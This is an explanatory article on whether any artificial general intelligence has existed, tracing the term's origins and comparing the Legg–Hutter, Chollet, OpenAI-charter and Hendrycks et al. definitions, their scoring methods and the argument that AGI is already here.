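# Whether any artificial general intelligence has existed to date

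## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system that can handle a wide range of cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Definitions differ on how wide the range must be and how well the system must perform across it. For decades the standard answer was that no such system existed, as far as anyone knew. Reference works still give that answer. An entry from EBSCO calls AGI "yet-unrealized", and IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* says that some systems beat every human at one thing but are not general. That answer is now disputed. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was saying that AGI may have arrived, or be close, with its new model Astra.

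### Narrow and general AI

Narrow AI is competent at one task or a small family of tasks. Deep Blue, a chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence and, according to IBM, does so better than any scientist. Neither can do the other's task. Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026) note in *Pathways to AGI* that Google's search engine has outdone any single person at recalling facts for at least a decade, that Excel works through complex financial equations instantly, and that nobody calls the search engine an AGI. Everyone in this dispute agrees that machines have long surpassed people at some tasks.

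AI systems may not divide neatly into "narrow" and "general". Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), propose five levels of generality, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes their criticism that earlier work treated generality as binary. If generality comes in degrees, someone has to decide how general a system must be to count as AGI, since the systems themselves don't determine that threshold.

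### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper prepared for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud argued that self-replicating factories and machine intelligence would destabilise relations between armed powers. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant systems that match or beat the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can take over from a human mind in practically any phase of industrial or military operations. He did not require them to copy the brain or be conscious. He cared about whether they could replace people in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle.

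Hardly anyone in computer science seems to have noticed Gubrud's paper. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that "in 2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond, and were unhappy with their working title, "Real AI". He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Legg dates this to 2001, and other authors follow him. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He had also considered "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using, but he objected that its opposite, "weak AI", was an odd description of Deep Blue, and that the philosopher John Searle had already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether computers have minds.

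In *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) use the term for research that openly aimed to engineer general intelligence in the short term. In its first decade, the term referred both to a machine that could stand in for people and to a research programme, and neither use came with a test that anyone could run.

Goertzel never thought "artificial general intelligence" was a perfect name. He concedes that no real intelligence will ever be totally general. Some systems are just more general than others, and how general a system is differs from how intelligent it is.

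### Four properties in one word

A laptop might have two programs on it. One plays chess better than any human but does nothing else. The other is a mediocre general assistant. It drafts a passable letter, makes a mistake or two when explaining a tax form, translates a recipe, and plays chess badly.

An AI assistant has far more generality (the range of tasks a system can handle) than a chess program, but the chess program has a far higher level of performance (how well a system does its tasks). Neither ranks above the other on both measures. As real examples of the two kinds, Musser contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate.

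*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) gives an exact way to separate capability from generality. Because any agent with limited resources must fail somewhere, it defines generality as comprehensive performance up to a level of difficulty. If the assistant manages nearly every easy task in every subject but almost no hard ones, its capability is low and its generality is high. Another system that solves the same number of tasks, but solves some very hard ones and fails some very easy ones, has the same total score but lower generality. On this definition, being brilliant at some tasks while failing at others that people find easy lowers generality itself, which matters a good deal for present-day systems.

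The ability to learn is separate from the ability to do tasks. If someone tells the assistant on Monday how the office files its invoices, and it follows the instruction until the conversation closes but starts from nothing on Tuesday, it has used the information without gaining a skill. Researchers use the term continual learning for acquiring lasting skills and knowledge after training, from experience in use. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that sorts AI systems into levels, treats the ability to learn new tasks as a prerequisite for generality. It also discusses the computer scientist Murray Shanahan's definition of an AGI as a system that can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human can. Under a definition like Shanahan's, a system that does well on every task in a long list might still not count as an AGI, because doing the tasks doesn't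 prove that it could have learned them.

Autonomy is how much a system does without a person directing it. Letting an assistant work through an inbox overnight increases its autonomy but not its range or skill. A thermostat runs unattended for years but only controls temperature. OpenAI's charter nevertheless includes autonomy in its definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, which seems clearer because a developer can raise or lower a system's autonomy by changing its permissions.

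### Two readings of the question

"Has any AGI existed?" can mean either whether a human-level AGI has existed or whether even a limited one has. A human-level AGI at least matches a stated human comparator across most cognitive tasks. A limited AGI has wide generality, even if it performs well below skilled humans. Answering yes to the human-level question implies answering yes to the limited one, but not the reverse, because a mediocre assistant that is general enough would be a limited AGI while being nowhere near human level.

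Morris and colleagues published a very similar pair of answers. Their scale combines breadth with depth. A general system is "Emerging" if it equals or slightly beats an unskilled human at most tasks, and "Competent" if it reaches at least the median of skilled adults at most of them. They rated the chatbots of September 2023 as competent at short essays and simple coding, but as emerging at most other things, including mathematics and factual accuracy. They therefore placed ChatGPT and its rivals under "Emerging AGI" and marked "Competent AGI" as not yet achieved. The systems they rated are now three years old, and they called the ratings approximate because there was no standard set of tasks.

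The ratings also leave unclear whether an "Emerging AGI" is a weak form of AGI or an early stage that is not yet AGI. The paper supports both readings, since the label contains the word "AGI" but the team says that "Competent AGI" is the level that best matches what most people had meant by the term.

The term "human-level" also causes problems. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) opens with a joke in which a company unveils a human-level AI that fails when a visitor asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number. The makers explain that most people would fail too. The story shows that a system could match people without being general, because humans are themselves limited in what they can do. The standard also depends on which people the system is compared with. One definition collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) sets the bar at an average human,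 whereas the "Competent" level compares a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. The second bar is much higher, because the average adult cannot write a computer program or read Portuguese.

### What it would take to refute the traditional claim

The traditional claim is that, as far as is known, no AGI has existed. One clear case would refute it. Defending it requires grounds for ruling out every system to date, but these need not be examined one by one. If the most capable current system falls well short of a definition of AGI, its weaker predecessors very probably do too.

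The question covers past systems as well as current ones, so a system that its makers have since switched off still counts. As long as the definition stays fixed, the true answer can change from no to yes but not back.

The qualification "as far as is known" allows for two possibilities. A laboratory might have an AGI that it has told nobody about, or a system that millions of people use might already meet a definition of AGI that nobody has properly checked it against. In either case, the claim "no AGI has existed" would be false, but with the qualification it would have been true when it was made.

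Deciding whether a system is an AGI requires a definition, and most short definitions are incomplete. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) finds that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three things unspecified: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. Fletcher and Vu Khan find a similar gap in AI companies' definitions, where the comparison could be with the best person at each task, a person picked at random, the average of everyone, or humanity working together. Without these details, two people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is an AGI.

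Evidence that an artificial general intelligence has existed has to concern a single system. Deep Blue played chess and AlphaFold predicts protein structures, but their combined abilities don't show that either system is general. Nor should abilities be combined across two models from one company, or across two configurations of the same model.

The remaining requirement is access to the system. Outsiders can test a released model, but for an unreleased one they must rely mostly on the developer's account, and the developer may have a financial interest in the answer. Fletcher and Vu Khan describe how this problem arises in the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, which attaches legal consequences to a declaration of AGI and requires independent experts to verify any such declaration.

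### The systems in dispute and how people test them

Almost every current candidate is built on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that its developers train to predict the next word of a text, and then to answer questions, reason and use tools. Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, considers predicting words a special task because doing it well takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. An LLM might otherwise look as narrow as a chess engine, since predicting words is a single task.

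An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. Developers usually make one by giving an LLM tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and placing it in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the job is done or the budget runs out. The loop adds autonomy and can also improve performance, since a model that sees the result of a mistake has a chance to correct it.

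A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. The tasks are typically things like exam questions and coding problems. Fletcher and Vu Khan object that these are closed worlds with well-specified answers, whereas people often show their intelligence when goals conflict and information is missing. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the DeepMind levels, criticizes existing benchmarks for not covering the full breadth of human cognition and for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. Morris and colleagues note that failing some tasks in one proposed set of five may show that a system is not an AGI, but it is unclear whether passing all five would show that it is one.

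The harness is the software around a model during a test. It passes the model its observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. One critic, a panellist at the World Science Festival, described it as "loops and conditionals, python interpreters", and said that most of the progress of the last couple of years had come from such additions and not from making models larger. Even if the critic is wrong, anyone who reads a test score needs to know whether it reflects the model alone or the model with its harness. If engineers wrote the harness with that particular test in mind, the score partly reflects their skill.

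### Four answers

Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig have argued since 2023 that AGI already exists, because language models perform competently even at tasks they were not trained for. Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, called their essay "goal-post shifting", and those who share his view hold that no system has yet had the reliability, the capacity to learn or the resourcefulness that the term requires. A third group accepts that a limited AGI has existed but denies that a human-level one has. The DeepMind ratings imply the same if an "Emerging AGI" counts as an AGI. Others think the question has no definite answer, because the verdict on the same system changes with the definition and because, as *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues, "the level of a human" has no well-defined reference point.

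## The main definitions of AGI and how each could be tested

Four definitions of AGI recur in the dispute, and testing them requires very different kinds of evidence: success in every environment that a computer could simulate, speed of learning, paid work, and the mental abilities that psychologists test in people. The first two are strictly definitions of intelligence, not AGI, but they were written with general intelligence in mind.

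### Achieving goals in every kind of environment

Shane Legg, who proposed the name "artificial general intelligence", later worked with Marcus Hutter on a mathematical definition of machine intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) condenses definitions by psychologists and AI researchers into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then expresses that phrase as a formula.

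Legg and Hutter define an agent as anything that takes in information and acts on it, including a person pressing buttons. In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, someone tosses two 50-cent coins each round and the player guesses how many will come up heads. A correct guess wins both coins. With fair coins the best guess is always one, but a player who keeps seeing two heads should work out that the coins are biased and change the guess. The player can learn what counts as success from the rewards, as a dog does from treats, without having the game explained.

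The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent. Formally it is a rule that gives the probability of each action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, which is a similar rule for the next observation and reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment over an unlimited future. Legg and Hutter only admit environments where this total can't exceed 1, which puts all of them on the same scale.
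- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A long random string has high complexity, since there is generally no short program that produces it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ is an instruction to multiply performance by weight in every environment that a computer could simulate, and add up the results.
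- Υ(π) (upsilon) is the total, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Ordinary intelligence tests reward people for following it. If a test gives the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the right answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58, but anyone who answered 58 would be marked wrong.

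The weights favor simple environments so heavily that a mediocre generalist can score far higher than a perfect specialist. Suppose a simple environment takes 5 bits to describe and a complicated one takes 20. Their weights are 1/32 and about 1/1,000,000. A generalist that collects half the available reward in the simple environment gains about 0.016. A specialist that handles the complicated one perfectly gains about 0.000001, roughly 16,000 times less. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue's universal intelligence is very low, because it can only play chess, which is complex enough to carry little weight. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher.

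Nobody can calculate Υ exactly because it depends on K, which nobody can calculate. Proving that a program is the shortest one that does a job requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time, and no general method can tell whether they will ever finish. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can get closer to the true value but never reach it.

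A tester could still estimate Υ by generating programs at random, treating each one as an environment, and weighting the agent's results by program length. But the estimate would depend on the programming language. A task that takes few bits to write in one language may take many in another, so its weight changes, and two agents can swap ranks. Legg and Hutter expect this to make little difference for highly capable agents, as long as the language is simple, but they concede that they have no elegant solution. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. Without that principle, testers would have to choose other weights, and the ranking could change again.

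Even a perfect estimate of Υ wouldn't settle whether a system is an AGI, because the scale has no threshold for general intelligence. Its maximum is the score of AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward and that no computer could run. The human score would be an obvious threshold, but it is unknown. Legg and Hutter even raise the possibility that people would do no better than some machine learning algorithms, since much of the human brain specialises in handling information from the human senses. Their measure can justify ruling out a chess computer, but it can't be used to decide whether a broad but flawed LLM is general enough.

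### Learning new skills efficiently

*Universal Intelligence* raises the old question of whether a young child, who learns faster, is as intelligent as an adult, who can do more. Legg and Hutter side partly with the child, because their formula penalises an agent for reward missed while learning. But the formula also gives an agent full credit for having the right knowledge built in.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine, because developers can raise a machine's skill as much as they like with training data or built-in knowledge. He would therefore discount skill that comes from these sources. People can't rely on them to the same extent. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and could presumably have learned many other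 things in the same way. A chess program's skill reflects the general intelligence of the researchers who wrote it. Chollet thinks this is why people stop describing a feat as intelligent once a machine can do it, which others have called moving the goalposts. On his account, those people had mistaken the product of intelligence for intelligence itself.

François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience, and how difficult it is to generalise from that experience to the test. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) restates this as the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure the system needed. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 20 hands and the other after 20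 million, they are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent by this definition.

Chollet also gives a formal version. In a training phase, the task presents a situation, and the system produces a "skill program", a set of instructions for handling that task. The skill program responds, a scoring function returns feedback, and the system uses the feedback to write a better skill program. This repeats until training ends. The tester then freezes the last skill program and runs it on new situations. Its average score is its measured skill. To judge the intelligence of the system that wrote it, the tester has to compare that skill with the system's prior knowledge and amount of practice.

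It isn't clear which part of this scheme an LLM corresponds to. One of Chollet's examples of an intelligent system is the algorithm that trains a game-playing network, and the finished network is only the skill program. By analogy, the process that trained the LLM would be the intelligent system, and the LLM would be the skill program. But another of his examples is a program that takes a new puzzle and writes a solution to it, which a current LLM can also do. If the LLM is therefore the intelligent system, everything it took in during training counts as prior knowledge, and a tester would have to subtract an enormous and poorly documented quantity.

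The basic version also starts each task with a blank memory. Chollet does this for simplicity and says one could extend the scheme to lifelong learning. Without that extension, a system that forgot everything between tasks could do very well if it learned quickly within each one. So even a definition centred on learning doesn't automatically require continual learning.

For a fair comparison with people, Chollet wants tests that draw only on knowledge humans are born with. He takes his list from developmental psychology:

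- objects hold together, persist, and affect each other by contact
- some objects are agents that pursue goals
- small numbers can be compared, added and subtracted
- space has basic properties such as distance, direction, and inside and outside

A test of this kind can't use words, arrows, or pictures of cats, since people have to learn what those are. Chollet built a set of grid puzzles to fit these rules, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). He also warns against using such a test on systems with more prior knowledge than it assumes, which, read strictly, might exclude every LLM.

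Like the Legg–Hutter measure, this one has no pass mark. For that reason, *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* treats general intelligence as a matter of degree. Someone also has to decide which tasks count and how much weight each gets. Chollet acknowledges that this choice is subjective, and says that for human-like intelligence the tasks should be ones that matter to humans. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, one speaker doubts that "the sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is one sign of it. Chollet would probably not object, since he never offered his definition as the only valid one.

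### Outperforming people at paid work

OpenAI adopted a charter in April 2018, and The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported on it that month. The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on what a system can do, regardless of how it gained the ability, which a company that sells AI has a reason to care about. The definition is hard to check against the labour market because OpenAI doesn't specify which work, whose performance, or how to count "most".

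"Economically valuable work" could mean all paid work, including nursing, bricklaying and driving, or only work that can be done at a computer. The charter makes no exception for physical labour, so on a plain reading, a system without a capable robot body could not do a large share of the work that counts. Which work counts also depends on the date. Calculating by hand was a paid occupation until machines took it over. If the list of valuable work drops whatever machines have taken over, a system could keep improving without getting closer to the threshold. A fixed list, such as the jobs that existed in 2018, would avoid this, but the charter doesn't include one.

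The charter also doesn't specify which humans a system must outperform, a gap that Fletcher and Vu Khan found in AI companies' definitions generally. An LLM that drafts a better contract than a random passer-by may still draft a worse one than a solicitor. "Outperform" is just as vague. A system might do slightly worse work than a professional in a hundredth of the time and at a thousandth of the cost, and many employers would choose it. Whether it outperforms the professional depends on whether speed and cost count.

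Whether a system outperforms humans at "most" work can depend on how work is measured. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, of whom 60 do physical work for £20,000 a year each and 40 do office work for £50,000 each. A system that outperforms only the office workers fails the definition if work is measured by number of workers, because it covers just 40% of them. It passes if work is measured by wages, because office workers earn £2 million of the £3.2 million total, or 62.5%.

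OpenAI's GDPval benchmark comes closer to a test. It measures how often a model wins or ties in comparisons on work tasks. OpenAI reports a score of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, a predecessor of Astra. This high score doesn't show that GPT-5.5 met the charter's definition, because it counts ties as well as wins, and completing individual assignments on request doesn't show that a model could do a whole job without supervision. The figure also comes from the company that makes the model.

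OpenAI hasn't kept to one wording either. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which leaves out both autonomy and economic value. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a statement by the chief executive, still gives the mission as making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but doesn't define AGI.

OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly also considered a financial criterion, by which AGI would be an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Accountants could check this, but critics have pointed out that the iPhone also generates billions without being generally intelligent. Economic results can also understate a system's abilities, because employers, customers and regulators may not let it do a job until long after it is able to. Labour statistics alone therefore can't rule out that a system meets the charter's definition.

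### Matching a well-educated adult

The critics who brought up the iPhone wanted to measure mental abilities, not economics. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AGI to be at least as versatile and proficient in its mental abilities as a well-educated adult. The 33 signatories include Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI scientists, and Gary Marcus, who had called earlier reports of AGI greatly exaggerated. Of the four definitions, only this one specifies both a human standard for comparison and a passing score.

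Hendrycks and colleagues chose what to test using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Most major intelligence tests for people now follow it. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning and memory, and each of those into narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted it into ten domains worth 10 percentage points each, so that 100% means AGI. The score excludes physical skills such as movement and touch.

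"A Definition of AGI" splits the 10 points in each domain among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, gives 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction (finding the rule behind a pattern), 2 for working out what other people know or believe, 1 for planning, and 1 for adapting to a rule the tester never states. The example planning task is to schedule a 14-day trip to three cities with limited flights and a friend to meet on certain dates. The table gives the results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

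| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Half the points for induction, and the point for adapting to unstated rules |
| Working memory (holding and changing information in mind) | 2 | 4 | All the points for sound, most of those for images and video, half of those for linking the senses |
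| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | All 4 points for not inventing facts, and 2 of 6 for fluency |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning and scanning, half of perception, some image and video generation |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm and musical judgement, and 1 of 3 points for its voice |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Seven of ten timed tasks, including reaction time |
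| Total | 27 | 57 | |

GPT-5 lost 43 points, 22 of them in the three memory domains. It scored zero on long-term memory storage, which covers tasks such as recalling the name of someone it met yesterday or formatting a balance sheet to a standard that a colleague explained earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues think this lack of long-term storage is perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI.

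"A Definition of AGI" also argues that developers hide such gaps with workarounds, which it calls "capability contortions". An LLM with a very large context window, the text it can take into account at once, can seem to remember a project by rereading all of it every time. The paper says this takes a lot of computation and fails on work that builds up over days or weeks. Likewise, a search tool can supply facts that the model would otherwise invent. A defender of current systems could reply that people use notebooks and search engines too. Whether a workaround counts depends partly on whether the system being tested is the LLM alone or the LLM with its tools and harness.

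Some of the lost points seem less important. Speed accounts for 7 of the 43, and one speed task is to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. Being slow with a mouse may not make a system less general.

The pass mark is also higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested ability, not someone who merely has a university degree. Many graduates would score lower because they have forgotten their calculus or can't keep a beat. A system could therefore match many well-educated people and still not score 100%.

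The framework lists tasks with examples instead of a fixed set of questions, so anyone can apply it with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train their models on the answers. But because graders choose the tests and score the results by hand, two careful graders could reach different totals for the same model.

The 57% total is now used well outside the paper. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, for example, uses it when weighing whether current systems qualify. But the figure describes one model from 2025, and developers have since released several stronger ones. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The team had called a score of 100% unlikely within a year of the paper, but they have published no score for Astra or its rivals that would confirm that forecast.

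Signatories to an agreed definition haven't always used it, either. When the head of the chipmaker Nvidia announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, Marcus objected that the announcement gave no definition. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* argues that Marcus then used a different list of ten requirements, taken from a bet, and that several of them look more like superintelligence than AGI. Forrester is a consultancy with its own view to promote, but a stable definition is of little use if people on either side switch to another when a new model comes out.

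### How to combine ten scores into one

A single overall score can hide a serious weakness. A system that scores 100 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth has an arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, of 90. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0 because one score is 0. Its lowest score is also 0, as is its harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more heavily than the geometric mean.

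| Scores in ten domains | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 in all ten | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 100 in nine, 10 in one | 91 | 79 | 53 | 10 |
| 100 in nine, 0 in one | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hendrycks and colleagues recognize that a total score can hide a severe weakness. They give the example of a system that scores 90% in total but has no long-term memory storage, which they say would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile beside the total. Averaging can't produce a false pass under their rule, because they require 100% for AGI and a system can average 100% only by scoring 100% in every area. However, a total of 57% could be misread as meaning that a system is more than halfway to AGI.

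Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that averaging is wrong in principle because it lets a strength in one area make up for a failure in another. In people, he points out, mental abilities depend on each other, and a poor working memory limits reasoning. Engineers know the same pattern from machines whose weakest part limits the whole. He proposes a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

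AGI(p) = ((1/n) Σ sᵢ^p)^(1/p)

Here n is the number of domains and sᵢ is the score in domain i. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores reduce the result more. The result becomes the geometric mean at 0 (where the formula needs a special case) and the harmonic mean at −1, and it approaches the lowest score as p goes towards minus infinity. Fourati averages the result over all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. His arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is 58%, one point above the total Hendrycks and colleagues published.

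The 24% is less precise than it looks because it depends partly on an arbitrary choice. GPT-5 scores zero for long-term storage, so its true geometric mean is 0, but Fourati reports 16 because he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. A number a thousand times larger, though still tiny, would have roughly doubled the geometric mean, since the tenth root of 1,000 is about 2. He also notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores on a hard reasoning benchmark, but the scales are unrelated, so the closer match could be a coincidence.

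Strict averages also make small improvements look huge. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 out of 100 for long-term storage and is otherwise unchanged. Using the published scores, the arithmetic mean would rise from 57 to 60, but the geometric mean would rise from 0 to about 54. Going from no long-term memory to a poor one is a real change, but it's hard to believe that it takes a system from nothing to more than halfway to AGI.

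A profoundly deaf adult who doesn't speak is also a counterexample. They could score 0 for auditory processing, which would make their geometric mean 0 whatever they scored elsewhere, yet few people would deny that they have general intelligence. The psychologist David Wechsler redesigned intelligence tests in part because the older ones put deaf people at a disadvantage. Fourati's point is stronger for some domains than others. A system that can't retain anything it learns lacks an ability most people would consider essential to general intelligence, whereas a system that can't hear may only need a transcript. An averaging formula can reflect that difference only if someone first decides which abilities are essential.

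### Using human tests on machines

Hendrycks and colleagues also assume that tests designed for people measure the same thing in machines. Psychologists have reason to trust these tests for people because a child's score predicts later school results, and people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Legg and Hutter point out that tests for animals are much harder to validate. If success were measured by number of offspring, they write, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Tests for machines are similarly hard to validate because there is no agreed outcome that a machine's score should predict.

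Some test items become meaningless when given to a machine. Memorising lists and doing sums once looked like marks of intelligence, but Legg and Hutter observe that both are trivial for a computer. They also object to the IQ scale, which ranks a person within a population. The population of AI systems changes with every release, so a machine's IQ could fall even if the machine stayed the same. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this problem by awarding points for tasks rather than rank.

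Chollet's objection is harder to answer. Human intelligence tests assume that test-takers have certain knowledge, but the designers never list it, so nobody can tell how much of a machine's score comes from knowledge its developers supplied. A person who solves an unfamiliar kind of puzzle shows an ability to cope with new things, but an LLM that solves it may have trained on thousands of that kind. Hendrycks and colleagues advise testers to reword questions or use similar but distinct ones. That would catch a model that has memorised the answers, but perhaps not one that has practised that type of question extensively.

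This makes high scores weaker evidence than low ones. GPT-5's 10 out of 10 for mathematics might reflect general ability or heavy training on mathematics. Its 0 for long-term memory storage is more informative, because practice questions could not have caused it and a well-educated adult would score far higher. The framework therefore gives good grounds for saying that GPT-5 was not a human-level AGI. If a later model scored 100%, critics could still question whether the score came from general ability or from training on similar tasks.

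### What each definition requires

None of the four papers classified a system of its day as an AGI, though only Hendrycks and colleagues gave numerical scores to particular systems.

| Definition | Comparator | What must be shown | Its authors' verdict on systems of their day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter, 2007 | None. The ceiling is a theoretical agent, AIXI | High expected reward across all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones. No pass mark | Deep Blue's score would be very low, because it only plays chess |
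| Chollet, 2019 | Humans, with the knowledge they are born with | Efficient learning of new skills, after allowing for prior knowledge and experience. No pass mark | AI had succeeded only at narrow tasks and could not adapt to new ones without much help from researchers |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | "Humans", not specified further | High autonomy, and better performance than humans at most economically valuable work | AGI was still to be built, and its timing was uncertain |
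| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | A well-educated adult who has mastered all the tested abilities | 100% across ten cognitive domains of equal weight | Not AGI: 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5 |

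## The view that AGI already exists

Most people who think AGI already exists argue that a system can qualify without doing well on every mental ability. They compare an LLM with an ordinary person, and argue that anyone who considers the person generally intelligent should say the same of the LLM. In 2023 they based their case on the range of tasks LLMs could attempt. By 2026 they could also point to how well LLMs did some of the hardest tasks.

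### The argument from range

In October 2023, Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Norvig, its former director of research, argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that ChatGPT and its rivals were AGI. They admitted that these models invented court cases and got simple sums wrong, but compared them to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards. People still call ENIAC the first general-purpose electronic computer because its users could program it for many kinds of calculation. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expected people to look back on the LLMs of 2023 as the first AGIs.

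"Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here" listed five kinds of generality in LLMs. The models could discuss any topic that people had written about online, use that information in many different tasks, and converse in dozens of languages. Some could process images, sound or signals from a robot as well as text. LLMs could also perform a new task from a description or a few examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning.

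Agüera y Arcas and Norvig base their argument mainly on in-context learning, which they think separates general systems from narrow ones because it lets an LLM attempt anything a user can describe. In one of the essay's examples, a user asks for "equiantonyms", pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, such as "love" and "hate". Nobody had to build an equiantonym program, because the user can explain the idea in a sentence. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, could only diagnose bacterial infections and recommend treatments, since that was all its engineers had planned for.

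Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed that LLMs were competent at nearly every information task people can do, provided the task could be put into words and its result measured. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis replied that this was obviously false. LLMs could not competently check a claim or cross-examine a hostile witness, they wrote, and Marcus's nine-year-old was better at multiplying five-digit numbers. The arithmetic objection is now much weaker. In the lecture *The Case for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chen, one of the philosophers who now defend the view that AGI already exists, points to gold-medal performance at international mathematics competitions.

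A more lasting problem is that the essay treats general intelligence as a scorecard with many dimensions but never specifies what scores would be high enough to count as AGI. Mitchell (2024), a computer scientist writing in *Science*, cited the "already here" claim as an example of confident talk about AGI, then pointed out that researchers still dispute what the term means, or whether it means anything coherent. Marcus, in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, accused Agüera y Arcas and Norvig of fitting the definition to whatever AI systems happened to be doing.

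Computer scientists have an exact test for whether a machine such as ENIAC is a general-purpose computer: given enough time and memory, it can carry out any calculation that any other computer can. No equivalent test exists for intelligence. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran makes a similar point in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. He doubts that Alan Turing, the mathematician who worked out the theory of universal computers, would have applied the idea of universality to intelligence.

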